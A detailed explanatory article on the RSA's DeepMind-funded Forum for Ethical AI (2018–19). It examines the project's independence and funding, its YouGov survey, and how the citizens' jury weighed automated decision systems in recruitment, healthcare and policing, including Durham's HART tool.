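# The RSA's Forum for Ethical AI: origins, DeepMind partnership and aims, 2018–19

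## How the RSA and DeepMind set up the project, and who led it

The Forum for Ethical AI was a public engagement project of the RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce), a charity and research body in London. During 2018 the RSA brought together between 25 and 29 citizens from England and Wales and asked them under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, paid for the exercise. The RSA published the final report in October 2019.

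*Democratising decisions about technology* (2019), the final report of the RSA's Forum, defines an automated decision system (ADS) as a computer system that makes a decision about a person or a business, or informs one that somebody else makes. The definition covers systems with and without AI. Credit scoring is a familiar, long-standing example. A newer one at the time was the Harm Assessment Risk Tool of Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, which sorts arrested people into risk categories to help officers decide whom to refer to a programme that aims to reduce reoffending.

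A citizens' jury is a small, diverse group of members of the public who hear expert witnesses, deliberate over several days and answer a set question. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Forum's first report, by Balaram, Greenham and Leonard, jurors answer with the wider community in mind and look for a consensus or at least a compromise, whereas people in a focus group give their own opinions. Jurors deliver their answer as a statement with recommendations, and the institutions with power over the matter typically reply in public.

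### The RSA and its Citizens' Economic Council

The RSA is more than 260 years old and has about 30,000 members, whom it calls Fellows. According to its *2019–20 Impact Report and Financial Accounts* (2020), Fellows' subscriptions are its main source of income, and it also earns money from a hospitality business at its London house and receives grants for particular projects. The Forum was one of these grant-funded projects.

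The RSA modelled the forum on its earlier Citizens' Economic Council, in which a representative group of citizens worked through economic questions until the project ended early in 2018. Matthew Taylor, the RSA's chief executive, wrote in the foreword to the 2018 report that the council had persuaded the Bank of England to set up citizens' panels to inform the Bank's regional advisers. This is the RSA's own account of its success, but it explains why the organisation hoped that another powerful institution would listen to a group of citizens and then start consulting citizens regularly. Taylor wanted such methods to move from the margins of policy making into ordinary democratic practice.

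Unlike the project it was modelled on, the new project was about AI and was backed by a company, DeepMind, that developed the technology the citizens would discuss.

### DeepMind Ethics & Society

The money came through DeepMind Ethics & Society, a new research unit in the company that Legassick and Harding (2017) announced on 3 October 2017 in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. The unit aimed to help engineers apply ethics in their daily work and to help the wider public foresee and steer what AI does. Legassick and Harding promised that it would fund research as well as conduct it, and would involve people from civil society.

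Verity Harding had previously led public policy for Google's European business, and Sean Legassick was a technology consultant. They headed a staff of eight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) reported that the unit had taken 18 months to prepare and planned to have about 25 people within a year. The Verge (2017) reported that six unpaid outside fellows, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, would advise the unit, and that it would work with the AI Now Institute at New York University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The RSA was therefore one outside partner among several. Another was the similarly named Royal Society (2017), Britain's academy of sciences, which announced on 4 October that it would hold a series of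 public lectures on AI with DeepMind.

DeepMind had a particular reason to care about public trust. In 2016 *New Scientist* revealed that the company had access to National Health Service (NHS) patient data from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* quoted a description of this access as "legally inappropriate", and SiliconANGLE tied the launch of the ethics unit directly to the affair. On DeepMind's own blog, Evans and Ganin (2018) listed the Royal Free agreement among recent "public trust traps", along with genetically modified foods and care.data, an NHS data scheme. Their post, *Stop, look and listen to the people you want to help*, was about a different exercise, a "listening summit" at which members of the public discussed how DeepMind's health business should deal with the NHS. Participants pointed out that in practice a company may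 put its contracts above its ethics.

A second sore point was the ethics board that DeepMind was to have when Google bought it in 2014. According to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), the board first met early in 2016, and its members and what they discussed remained a mystery. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told *Wired UK* that this board dealt with artificial general intelligence, a problem 10 to 30 years off, as Quartz noted. The new unit was separate from this board. In these circumstances, DeepMind could plainly benefit from a partnership with an old and respected charity. That does not discredit the partnership, but it is a reason to know its terms.

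### The announcement, and a reader's question

The RSA announced the project on its website, most probably in the last three months of 2017. One of the first comments under the post mentions a conference held on 20 November 2017. Tom Saunders referred to the RSA's "forthcoming" juries on criminal justice in *How to involve the public in the development of artificial intelligence*, a Nesta essay that looks back on 2017.

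The announcement promised juries on two themes, criminal justice and democratic debate. On criminal justice, the RSA cited US courts' use of software to estimate whether a defendant will offend while on bail, and a ProPublica investigation which found that one such tool in Florida was especially likely to wrongly flag black defendants. The democratic debate theme, which the RSA later dropped, mainly concerned the use of personal data to target voters. The juries were to use immersive scenarios to help participants understand the ethical issues.

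The RSA was vague about how it and DeepMind would divide the work. It wrote that the two would "co-produce a series of events to explore the field of AI and ethics". In the next sentence it gave itself alone the task of running the juries, but in the one after that it called the juries "these events", which left it unclear whether DeepMind would help produce them. The RSA also did not say who was paying.

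A reader named David, who knew of the ethics board that Google had agreed to, asked how the project was connected with it and how independent the project was of DeepMind and Alphabet. He added that he was interested in "the commercial interest and influence in this exercise". The RSA replied that its own team was running the project independently and would set up its own advisory board. The RSA thought that this board's independence from DeepMind, DeepMind's ethics board, Google and Alphabet "should address any concerns about commercial influence".

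The RSA replied courteously but answered only part of the question. It did not explain what powers the advisory board would have, and a board can be wholly independent of the funder and still have little say over a project. The RSA also did not mention money.

### The people

Another early commenter, Tracey Groves, was an RSA Fellow who ran a business ethics consultancy and had led citizens' juries on trust while a partner at the accountancy firm PwC. In March 2018 Groves went on to co-chair the first of two public online calls at which the RSA gathered issues for the jury, according to the RSA's notice for the call, *Ethics in the new machine age* (2018).

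The other chair was Brhmie Balaram, then a senior researcher at the RSA. After the calls, Balaram wrote the 2018 report with Tony Greenham and Jasmine Leonard, members of the Forum's programme team. At the end of May, in *The Ethics of Ceding More Power To Machines*, Balaram (2018) contrasted the fear that people are handing too much power to AI with the chance that such systems could make decisions fairer. Balaram also designed the jury process with Kayshani Gibbon, another RSA colleague, and with help from Diane Beddoes, the outside facilitator who led the sessions.

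By the time of the final report in 2019, a different person, Asheem Singh, had become prominent. Singh is the only person the RSA identifies as a co-author in the report's acknowledgments, and wrote the blog post that launched it. Taylor wrote the forewords to both reports. There is little public information about who was involved at DeepMind. Balaram and colleagues thanked Brittany Smith of DeepMind "in particular", but didn't say what Smith had done.

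The advisory board had nine members, and Simon Burall chaired it. Burall was then programme director of Sciencewise, a government programme that runs public dialogues on science and technology, so the chair knew the method well. The others were:

- Beth Singler, an anthropologist at Cambridge who studies AI
- David Edmonds, a philosopher and BBC documentary maker
- Ian Walden, a professor of information law at Queen Mary University of London
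- Maja Pantic, a computer scientist at Imperial College London
- Catherine Miller of Doteveryone, an organisation concerned with responsible technology
- Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency
- Rumman Chowdhury of the consultancy Accenture
- Wendy Tan White of the investment firm BGF Ventures

Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 list gives anyone an affiliation with DeepMind, Google or Alphabet, so the RSA kept its promise to readers on that point. The AI industry was still represented through Accenture, BGF Ventures and Samsung, where Pantic was a research director at the AI centre by 2019.

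In the 2019 report the RSA described Burall, the chair, as a senior associate of Involve, a charity that promotes public participation in decisions and helps the government run Sciencewise. In autumn 2018 Involve and DeepMind held three half-day roundtables on public engagement with the ethics of AI. Involve's *Report and Audited Financial Statements* (2019) lists this work for DeepMind among the charity's significant sources of funding in the year to March 2019. The briefing paper for the second roundtable, Involve's *Stimulating effective public debate on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, included the RSA's Forum among four engagement projects for the participants to review.

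Burall, who headed the main safeguard against DeepMind's influence, was an associate of Involve, which took DeepMind's money while the project was running. The RSA published the affiliation but did not mention the roundtables. It is not known whether Burall took part in them, and nothing here suggests that Burall acted improperly. British public engagement was a small field in those years. In June 2019 Edward Cox, a director at the RSA, joined Involve's trustees and became their chair.

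### How independent was the project?

Over two years the RSA described DeepMind's role in several ways that are hard to reconcile. In 2017 the two were to "co-produce" events. In 2018 Balaram and colleagues wrote that their report would have been impossible without the "generous support" of DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme, and called the RSA a partner of that programme. In the acknowledgments of the 2019 report the RSA thanked its "project partners DeepMind" for "funding the citizens' jury process", its plainest statement about money. The RSA gave its fullest account of the relationship in two sentences in Annex B of the same report, where it said that DeepMind commissioned the jury but "played no role in the process of devising or delivering the jury".

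On the day that report came out, Singh wrote on the RSA's website that the jury "was created in partnership with AI company DeepMind" and had an external facilitator. DeepMind was vaguer in *We want AI to benefit the world*, writing that it had "supported" the RSA and the Royal Society in carrying out citizens' juries and public discussions, whereas it had given several universities "unrestricted financial grants". The contrast suggests that DeepMind funded the RSA for a specified piece of work, as one would expect of a commission.

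The 2017 wording was a plan, and the RSA may have taken over the whole design of the jury afterwards, which would explain some of the disagreement. It would not explain why Singh's post and Annex B disagree, because the RSA published them together. Singh may have meant only that DeepMind paid, or the partnership may have covered the project as a whole while the denial in Annex B covers only the jury. The second reading fits the annex's opening statement that the RSA worked with DeepMind "throughout this project", though the annex does not specify on what.

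The word "commissioner" is also awkward, because a commissioner ordinarily decides that there will be a jury and what it is for. In its 2019 report, the RSA advised future organisers to start from purpose when choosing a method, and to ask what the commissioning organisation is trying to achieve. If that is right, it is hard to imagine a commissioner having no influence on the design. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that RSA staff and an outside facilitator designed the jury, people from outside DeepMind advised them, and DeepMind did not run the sessions.

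These safeguards are on the public record, and both reports disclose DeepMind's support. But neither organisation appears to have published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind approved the theme or the question, saw drafts, or could have delayed or stopped publication. The RSA credited the advisory board with ensuring "robust methodology and ongoing independence" in the findings, but did not describe the board's meetings or any advice that changed the work. One reader of Singh's post, an AI ethics adviser who had offered to contribute and received no reply, asked the RSA to explain its governance arrangements.

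The notes to the accounts in the RSA's *Impact Report 17 18* (2018) and *Impact Report 2019* (2019) break down the charity's income by type of payer and give no figure for DeepMind. Companies paid £445,000 towards RSA projects in the year to March 2018 and £847,000 in the year to March 2019, when most of the Forum's work took place. If the RSA recorded DeepMind's money under this heading, it received at most the total of the two figures, just under £1.3 million, from DeepMind in those years. The amount was probably well below that, since the figures include every other company that supported an RSA project, and some of DeepMind's money may have fallen into the following year.

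The same accounts roughly indicate how much the RSA could have depended on DeepMind's funding. In 2018–19 all its income from companies was £880,000, less than 8 per cent of its total income of £11.5 million, so the charity could have survived losing that money. However, companies supplied more than a quarter of its income for projects.

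## What the Forum was for and how it chose its question

The RSA believed that democracies should involve citizens in deciding how to use automated decision systems, not merely decide on their behalf. Balaram and colleagues argued for this in the 2018 report, where they also defined ethical AI and proposed a role for citizens' juries in government.

### The case for asking citizens

The RSA started from the spread of automated decision systems (ADS) into public services. British public bodies were exploring AI to plan infrastructure repairs, reduce tax fraud, rate schools and hospitals, and decide where to send police. Such uses involve trade-offs, for instance between privacy and security or between two notions of fairness, and facts alone cannot settle them. The RSA relied mainly on Virginia Eubanks for evidence of harm. Eubanks, an academic, studied American systems that determine eligibility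 for welfare, allocate social housing and estimate the risk of child abuse. She found that it was often impossible to tell how much a prediction had influenced an official's decision. Many of these systems used simple statistics rather than AI.

The RSA argued that companies, officials and experts were settling the trade-offs without the public. Human rights law protects people from the worst abuses, but the RSA thought it did not remove the mistrust that arises when a few people make critical decisions for everyone else, whereas public deliberation might. Citizens would learn the facts and then work out what they valued, and Balaram and colleagues cite some evidence that people who do this find it easier to compromise. Organisations would gain legitimacy, without which people who felt victimised by AI might resist even the uses that would benefit them. Taylor warned in his foreword of a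 "concerted backlash".

This argument aims both to have the public's values govern the systems and to have the public accept them, and these aims can conflict. Balaram and colleagues hoped that juries would improve governance "and/or increase the extent of public consent or active support". A jury that studied a police tool closely and rejected it would serve the first aim but defeat the second. The RSA did not say which mattered more, and DeepMind had an obvious interest in the second.

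Balaram and colleagues define ethical AI as AI "designed and implemented based on the public's values", which citizens and experts must articulate together through inclusive deliberation. They meant this to put values ahead of short-term profit, but the definition describes only a procedure and specifies no values. According to a note in the report, human rights and the rule of law limit any such dialogue. Within that limit, a system that most people liked and a minority suffered from could count as ethical, while a hospital tool that helped every patient could not if nobody had held a dialogue about it.

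### Society in the loop

Balaram and colleagues took their main theoretical idea from Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). Engineers have long used the term "human in the loop" for a person who supervises an automated process. According to Rahwan, this person catches errors, such as a credit system refusing an adult because somebody mistyped their age, and answers for any harm. Such supervision may be enough when everybody shares the same goal, as with landing a plane safely, but it is not enough for software that controls millions of driverless cars and might protect passengers at greater risk to pedestrians. In that case, society has to agree which values to trade against each other, who benefits and who loses out. Rahwan therefore defined society in the loop as a human in the loop plus a social contract.

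The RSA fitted this into a three-tier picture of decision-making. The decision taker, who may be a person or a machine, is at the centre. The institution accountable for the decision surrounds the decision taker, with its goals, culture and incentives, and society surrounds the institution, with its laws and beliefs. In Durham, for example, a custody officer takes the decision, the constabulary is accountable for it, and both work within English law and public attitudes to the police. A human in the loop connects the automated system to the institution, while society in the loop connects the institution to society. Balaram and colleagues thought the second connection was the one existing organisations lacked.

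They also claimed that public deliberation is essential to building it. Rahwan and co-workers had used a very different method, an online survey tool that collected more than 30 million decisions about moral dilemmas for driverless cars. A jury produces far fewer judgments, though better considered ones. Rahwan stressed that lawyers and ethicists cannot always state their expectations in a form that engineers can build into a system, and there is no reason to think that jurors would find this easier.

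### Juries in impact assessments

The RSA also proposed using citizens' juries to help review public agencies' automated systems. The AI Now Institute had recently designed an "algorithmic impact assessment", a five-stage process modelled partly on environmental assessments, in which a public agency would let communities review and comment on its automated systems. Michael Karlin, a Canadian official, had drafted a questionnaire for a similar purpose, covering what a system would affect and how much judgment officials would delegate to it. Balaram and colleagues proposed that the comment period for significant or controversial systems include a citizens' jury or similar panel, which would publish a statement explaining why it accepted the system, or under what conditions, if any, it would.

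Including a jury in an impact assessment would bring citizens in early. Peter MacLeod, who founded a Canadian organisation that runs such panels, complained that officials usually call public meetings after something has gone wrong or after they have made a decision. The RSA presented the Forum as a test of the idea, but the test was indirect. The RSA's jury considered automated decisions in general, and no agency had asked for its opinion, whereas a jury in an impact assessment would examine a particular system that an agency wanted to introduce, and the agency would need its comments.

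### From two themes to automated decisions

By March 2018 the RSA was planning one jury instead of several, but it still described criminal justice and democratic debate as "two of our key themes" and held an online call on each. The first call, on 14 March, was about criminal justice. For the second, a week later, the RSA announced a discussion of AI's effects on media reporting, the validity of news and the health of democracy.

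Within four weeks the RSA was asking the public about automated decisions in seven areas of life, and only one of these, the choice of content and advertisements online, had much to do with democratic debate. The RSA later explained that it had agreed the new focus with its advisory board, chiefly because ADS were spreading in the private and public sectors. It also cited a figure from the campaign group Big Brother Watch that 91 per cent of the matches made by South Wales Police's facial recognition system were wrong. These are good reasons for choosing ADS, but they do not explain why the RSA dropped democratic debate.

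### The YouGov survey

The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,074 UK adults online for the RSA on 16 and 17 April 2018, and weighted the results to represent the adult population. Only 32 per cent knew that AI was used in automated decision systems, compared with 84 per cent for self-driving cars. The 32 per cent is probably too low, because the question did not explain the phrase "automated decision systems". When the next question described particular uses, 49 per cent said they were familiar with automated decisions about online content.

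Balaram and colleagues suggested that the less familiar people were with a use, the less likely they were to support it. Their figures by area, in per cent, are as follows:

| Decisions about | Familiar | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online content and advertisements | 49 | 26 | 28 |
| Access to financial services | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Healthcare | 19 | 20 | 48 |
| Claims for social support | 19 | 17 | 52 |
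| Immigration | 14 | 16 | 54 |
| The workplace | 14 | 11 | 60 |
| Criminal justice | 9 | 12 | 60 |

Opposition rises almost steadily as familiarity falls, with a correlation of about −0.98 between the two columns. But there are only seven areas, and they differ in more than familiarity. A wrong decision about bail can put somebody in prison, which is far more serious than the nuisance of a badly chosen advertisement. People may oppose automation in the courts because the stakes are high, and might still oppose it if they knew more. Even in the two familiar areas, opponents outnumbered supporters.

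A better test would compare support for the same use among people who are and are not familiar with it. The RSA's report comes closest to this with a breakdown by age. Among people aged 18 to 24, 71 per cent were familiar with automated decisions about online content and 45 per cent supported them, compared with 36 and 20 per cent of those over 55. This fits the RSA's suggestion, but young people may like the technology more for other reasons.

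Asked to choose up to two worries from a list, 61 per cent of respondents chose AI's lack of the empathy needed for important decisions. The next most common worry, at 31 per cent, was that automation reduces people's responsibility for the decisions they implement. Another question found that 31 per cent looked forward to more accurate and consistent decisions, while 30 per cent did not look forward to anything. In response to the last question, 64 per cent were uncomfortable with more decisions being fully automated, even if better accuracy made this possible.

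When YouGov asked which of six measures would increase people's support for ADS, 24 per cent chose more public engagement by government and corporations. This is the most awkward result for the RSA, which charted it but did not discuss it. *Lack of public support for artificial intelligence risks 'concerted backlash'* (Trendall, 2018) reported the same figure. Engagement came fourth, behind a right to request an explanation of how a decision was reached (36 per cent), penalties for organisations that fail to monitor their systems properly (33 per cent) and common principles (26 per cent). A further 29 per cent said that nothing in particular would increase their support.

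The figure suggests that people wanted rules and remedies more than they wanted to be consulted. It does not show that juries fail to persuade, because few respondents can have had a citizens' jury in mind. A later British survey also suggests this preference for rules and remedies. In the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023), 62 per cent said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59 per cent wanted clear procedures for appealing to a human. The RSA was more hopeful about engagement, its own remedy, and concluded in a 2019 press release, *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, that engagement could significantly improve its survey figures.

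### The question

From the survey and their own research, Balaram and colleagues drew three issues for the jury: transparency and explainability, agency and accountability, and fairness. On the first, they distinguished a "black box" system, whose workings nobody can follow, from a black box process, in which an organisation hides how it reaches its decisions. An organisation can open up its process even when it cannot explain its algorithm. They thought the survey showed that citizens prefer explanations of the process to technical ones, since 36 per cent chose the right to an explanation of the steps and only 20 per cent chose limiting the technology to what a layperson could understand. But the second option restricts the technology's use and doesn't offer a technical explanation, so the comparison is weak evidence for that preference.

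The RSA then narrowed the discussion to case studies in recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. Recruitment and criminal justice were natural choices, as the survey had found the most opposition to ADS in the workplace and the justice system. The choice of healthcare is harder to explain, because opposition was stronger for immigration and social support than for healthcare, and welfare was central to the evidence from Eubanks. There is no evidence that DeepMind's work with the NHS influenced the choice.

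The question for the jury was: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use an automated decision system?" The RSA chose a single question to move the conversation from the ethics of AI in general to practical conditions. It is unclear whether DeepMind had a say in the wording. In a table of good practice in its 2019 report, the RSA wrote that the body commissioning a jury stays out of its delivery "but will be involved in setting the question". In the same table, it described its own project as independently designed and managed, but did not say who set the question. In its published answers to common questions, the RSA said it kept editorial control and DeepMind could offer views on the same basis as any other stakeholder.

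The words "if any" allow jurors to answer that no conditions would be good enough. Yet Balaram and colleagues wrote that the jurors "will not be weighing in on whether these systems should be used", but would consider what bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, could do to make the systems transparent, fair and accountable. Perhaps they meant only that jurors would not vote on particular systems, such as the one in Durham. But in the same report they complained that organisations had no guidance on whether ADS were appropriate at all in certain contexts, and suggested that citizens discuss this. Their plan for the jury therefore assumed that the systems would go ahead, even though the question let jurors reject them. The RSA later gave "Should the use of ADS be permitted in the criminal justice system?" as an example of a question for a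 future jury.

### Who would act on the answer

The most serious objection to the Forum's aims is that nobody with power had agreed to act on the jury's verdict. Balaram and colleagues used a "ladder of participation", which Sherry Arnstein introduced in 1969 to rank forms of public involvement by how much power they give citizens. The RSA's version has five rungs: informing, receiving, engaging, collaborating and empowering. It places citizens' juries on the top two, and the RSA describes the highest as one where an authority hands the decision over to the public. The RSA had no such decision to hand over, and neither report names a company or public body that had promised to adopt the jury's recommendations.

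The RSA answered that the organisation convening a jury does not commit itself to acting on the recommendations, but expects institutions with influence and authority to do so. If they did nothing, the RSA would explain why to the citizens and still publicise the findings. It also planned an autumn event where jurors would hear responses from important stakeholders. The RSA was honest about what a charity can do, but in doing so it conceded the objection, since a promise to explain inaction gives citizens no power over the decision. Its comparison with criminal trials has the same weakness, because a court has to act on a jury's verdict.

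Involve's *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019) made a related criticism. It described the RSA's work and similar projects as "one off moments" that could have only limited impact on policy because they lacked visibility in the wider debate about AI. It advised organisers to establish beforehand who would act on the results. Burall, who chaired the Forum's advisory board, was one of the paper's two authors, so he did work on Involve's project with DeepMind.

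The Forum is easier to defend as a trial of the jury method. Balaram and colleagues hoped that a successful jury would encourage public agencies to hold their own when they introduced new systems, which could happen even if nobody adopted this jury's recommendations. But they also wrote that the jury's answer was meant to inform government and corporate policies, and for that the RSA needed institutions willing to consider it.

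## How the citizens' jury and workshops were run, and what they concluded

### The jurors and their meetings

The RSA hired a market research company to find the jurors, and between 25 and 29 people from across England and Wales took part. They varied in age, ethnicity and social background. The RSA also wanted roughly equal numbers of people with positive, negative and neutral attitudes to technology. This was sensible because an invitation to spend four days discussing AI is likely to attract enthusiasts.

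The RSA was inconsistent about how far the jurors resembled the public. The summary of its 2019 report called them a "diverse, representative group", but a later table described the panel as "not strictly representative". Balaram and colleagues had said beforehand that it was not meant to be. The table is right, because 29 people chosen partly for their attitudes cannot represent two countries. The RSA also mentioned random selection without explaining how the company did it. The company may have drawn names at random or used a list of people who had signed up for paid research, who may differ from everyone else.

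The jurors met over the weekend of 12 and 13 May 2018, starting on the Friday evening, and again on Saturday 2 June and Saturday 13 October. Each received £175 for the first session, £80 for the second and £100 for the third, a total of £355. If everyone attended throughout, fees totalled between about £8,900 for 25 jurors and £10,300 for 29. The RSA also paid for travel, accommodation, breakfast and lunch. The fees average just under £89 a day, towards the lower end of the £80 to £120 the RSA considers good practice.

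It is unclear how much of this time the jurors spent deliberating. The RSA's final report counts four days, while Singh (2019) counts three and a half. The jury was originally meant to reach its conclusions in June and return in the autumn to hear how institutions responded. The final report treats 13 October as the jury's last day but gives no agenda for it. If the October meeting was mainly for hearing responses, the jurors had about three days to learn about the technology, examine three sectors and agree on an answer.

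They may also have forgotten some of what they heard in June over the next 19 weeks. The RSA noticed in May that jurors were much more confident on the second full day, after a night to digest the first, which is a good reason to keep sessions close together. It later conceded that the timetable might have influenced the deliberations.

### Learning about the technology

Diane Beddoes facilitated the sessions with help from RSA staff, whom she had trained to guide a discussion without taking sides. They first asked jurors about human decisions, such as how choosing a savings account differs from deciding whether an elderly parent should move into residential care. Some jurors went by instinct and others by method, but they readily agreed that no approach is free of mistakes, which gave them a fair standard for judging machines.

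Jess Montgomery of the Royal Society then helped explain data, algorithms and machine learning, comparing an algorithm to a recipe. Jurors tried a drawing program that guesses what the user is drawing, and read a Harry Potter chapter written with a predictive keyboard. The RSA found that seeing how hard it was to perfect even one narrow use of AI calmed some jurors' fears of machines with general intelligence. That reassurance depended on the state of the technology in 2018.

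The jurors listed speed, consistency and being impossible to bribe as advantages of automated decision systems, but they worried about hacking, officials losing their skills, and the impossibility of reasoning with a computer. Some rejected the idea that treating everyone identically is fair, because people's circumstances differ.

Fear of losing jobs came up throughout. The RSA wrote that some jurors needed "constant reassurance" that the systems were there to support people at work, and facilitators brought them back to the jury's question, which hung on the wall at every session. Facilitators have to keep a jury on its subject, but whether these systems would support workers or replace them was itself in dispute. A juror could reasonably make protecting jobs a condition of using the systems, and the jury eventually did so.

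### Recruitment

An employment lawyer presented the first case. Some employers were using algorithms to choose whom to interview, partly because a human recruiter's judgment can change with the time of day. The lawyer also described HireVue, a video interview product that scored candidates' tone of voice and facial expressions against those of existing staff. Jurors distrusted the behavioural science behind it. They also feared that a mostly white and male company would end up with a system favouring white men. They wanted to know the criteria for scoring candidates. But with the lawyer's help, they recognised that ordinary recruitment is not very transparent either and that candidates can exploit published criteria.

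The jurors were more open to automated decisions about the pay and promotion of existing staff than about hiring. The YouGov survey could not have found this difference, because it asked about hiring and promotion together. One juror preferred a machine because she believed her employer discriminated against her because of her age. The lawyer then pointed out that a system for choosing whom to promote could also indicate whom to dismiss. The RSA did not record whether this changed anyone's mind.

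### Healthcare

Johan Ordish of the PHG Foundation, a health policy body at the University of Cambridge, presented the healthcare case. It centred on InnerEye, software that marks out anatomy on CT scans to help specialists find and treat tumours. Jurors liked this and most of the other medical examples, but were more sceptical of automating the NHS's 111 telephone line. The RSA attributed their support to trust in the NHS and its regulators, and to sympathy for a service short of money. The jurors' main worry about data was that insurers might one day use information patients had given to the NHS.

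This seems to contradict the YouGov survey, in which opponents of automated decisions in healthcare far outnumbered supporters. Deliberation may have won the jurors over, but the examples also differed. YouGov's example was deciding what treatment to prescribe, whereas InnerEye helps a specialist read a scan. When the RSA later asked the jurors about a hypothetical system that predicted whether a patient would benefit from a treatment, they were much more wary, because some patients might lose out. The jurors' trust in the NHS therefore did not extend to every use it might make of AI.

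### Policing

The policing case was mainly about Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Arrested people whom HART rated a moderate risk were eligible for Checkpoint, a programme in which offenders avoided a criminal conviction by signing and keeping to a four-month contract with the police. Sheena Urwin, the constabulary's head of criminal justice, oversaw the tool and presented it with Marion Oswald, a University of Winchester academic who had helped write a framework for using such tools in policing.

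HART used a "random forest", which combines the results of many decision trees. Most of its 34 variables concerned past offending, but they also included gender and postcode. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and colleagues, 2018) describes how it was tested. Statisticians built the model from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, then compared its forecasts for nearly 15,000 events in 2013 with what happened over the following two years. The forecasts were right 62.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 52.7 per cent of the time for people whose outcomes turned out to be high-risk. The RSA's report gives only the overall figure, as 62 per cent.

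Jurors debated whether 62 per cent accuracy was enough. HART had three categories to choose from, so 62 per cent is better than it would be for a yes-or-no forecast, but the useful comparison is with a custody officer. One juror asked whether the desk sergeant would reach the same decision as the machine. Oswald and colleagues had found early on that officers and HART agreed only 55.5 per cent of the time. Thompson (2022) later reported in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART had been slightly more accurate than the officers.

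The jurors objected most persistently to HART's use of postcodes. Fair Trials, which campaigns against such tools, reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* that the constabulary fed the tool commercial postcode profiles with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". The RSA mentioned postcode data but not these profiles, so it is unclear whether the jurors knew about them.

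Even so, the jurors were slightly more open to HART than to the facial recognition cameras they discussed in later sessions. The RSA thought this might be because HART was meant to prevent crime rather than punish it. The jurors' main concern about the cameras was that the police were institutionally racist and would use them in racist ways. One juror said the bias lay in the people operating the system, who had chosen to use it at the Notting Hill Carnival. In the summary of its report, the RSA printed the first part of this remark under both policing and the NHS. Its use under the NHS is evidently a mistake, and makes a complaint about the police look like a comment on health workers.

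### Explaining a decision

In a separate session with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, jurors considered what people should be told about decisions in the same three sectors. One option was a counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have changed the result. For example, an unsuccessful job applicant might learn that another year's experience would have secured an interview.

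Jurors saw the point of counterfactual explanations in recruitment, where they wanted specific feedback to help them do better next time. Some thought them inappropriate for a patient refused treatment, who could do little about the factors behind the decision. One juror said that accepting the decision was what mattered in a medical case. Many objected to them in the case of HART because nobody can change their criminal record and few can easily change their postcode. Counterfactual explanations may even be offensive in such cases.

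For medical decisions, the jurors wanted to know which policy the NHS had followed, what alternatives the patient had and how to challenge the result. They also wanted a person to deliver the news face to face. They thought people assessed by HART should be told what Checkpoint was, what data the tool had used and which factors had counted most. These requests are the most useful part of the jury's work because they are specific enough for an organisation to write into a letter or a procedure. Separate citizens' juries for the ICO and the Turing Institute in 2019 reached similar conclusions. According to Wired-Gov's *ICO launch explainable AI interim report*, the strongest message from that research was that the need for explanations depends on context.

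### The two workshops

The RSA also held two workshops on facial recognition with young people from ethnic minorities, mostly men, who were especially likely to be affected by police use of the technology. A jury that roughly mirrors the population contains few such people, and the RSA thought the other jurors would drown out their experiences. The first workshop was with students at Goldsmiths in London in November 2018. The second was at Hackney Community College in February 2019, with participants whom Voyage Youth had recruited. Each workshop lasted between two and two and a half hours, and more than 20 people took part across the two.

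Adam Elliott-Cooper, who had worked with community groups that monitor police misconduct, helped design the workshops. They included a session on people's rights during a police stop and search. Participants described most of their encounters with the police as negative. Several thought the police should not use facial recognition unless it was perfect. One said that 70 per cent accuracy sounds acceptable to someone who is never at risk of being stopped. A couple of others thought a fully accurate system might be fairer than officers, because it would screen everyone. But participants pointed out that it matters who is in the database, and that a biased institution can use an accurate tool in a biased way.

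These arguments are sharper than most of what the RSA reported from the jury on the same subject, which supports its decision to hold the workshops. Balaram and colleagues had planned to use the workshops to test the jury's conclusions before the final event in October. But the workshops took place after that event, and the RSA did not say whether participants saw the jury's conclusions or whether their comments changed them.

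### The jury's conditions

The RSA sorted the jury's answer into three stages in the life of a system:

- At the design stage, organisations should train the system on unbiased data that represents minorities properly, collect no more data than they need, share it only in anonymous form and protect it from hackers. The system should make predictions and leave decisions to a trained person, who can take other factors into account.
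- At the creation stage, law and policy should state who is responsible for testing, monitoring and auditing the system. Sector bodies should set the standards for regular audits, and independent outsiders should carry them out. Organisations should have a back-up in case the system fails and protect groups that it may harm.
- At the application stage, organisations should train their staff, tell people when and how they use the system, explain particular decisions and allow appeals. The law should require explanations and protect people from discrimination. Safeguards should be stronger where more harm is possible, and there should be policies to protect people from unemployment.

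The RSA condensed the jurors' conditions into a seven-point toolkit, which leaves out several of them, including staff training, back-up systems and protection against unemployment. The most surprising omission is the human in the loop, which the RSA had said jurors considered crucial and which it mentions elsewhere in the summary.

Two of the conditions are also hard to combine. Jurors learned that the right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European data protection law, covered only decisions made wholly by machine. If a person were in charge of the final decision, as the jurors wanted, that right would no longer apply. Having both would require a new law, but the RSA did not point this out.

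The conditions may also take a lot of resources to meet. According to Fair Trials, Durham stopped using HART in 2021 and cited the resources needed to keep refining the model under proper ethical and legal oversight. The jury's request for audits still seems reasonable, because a police force without the resources to check such a tool should probably not use it.

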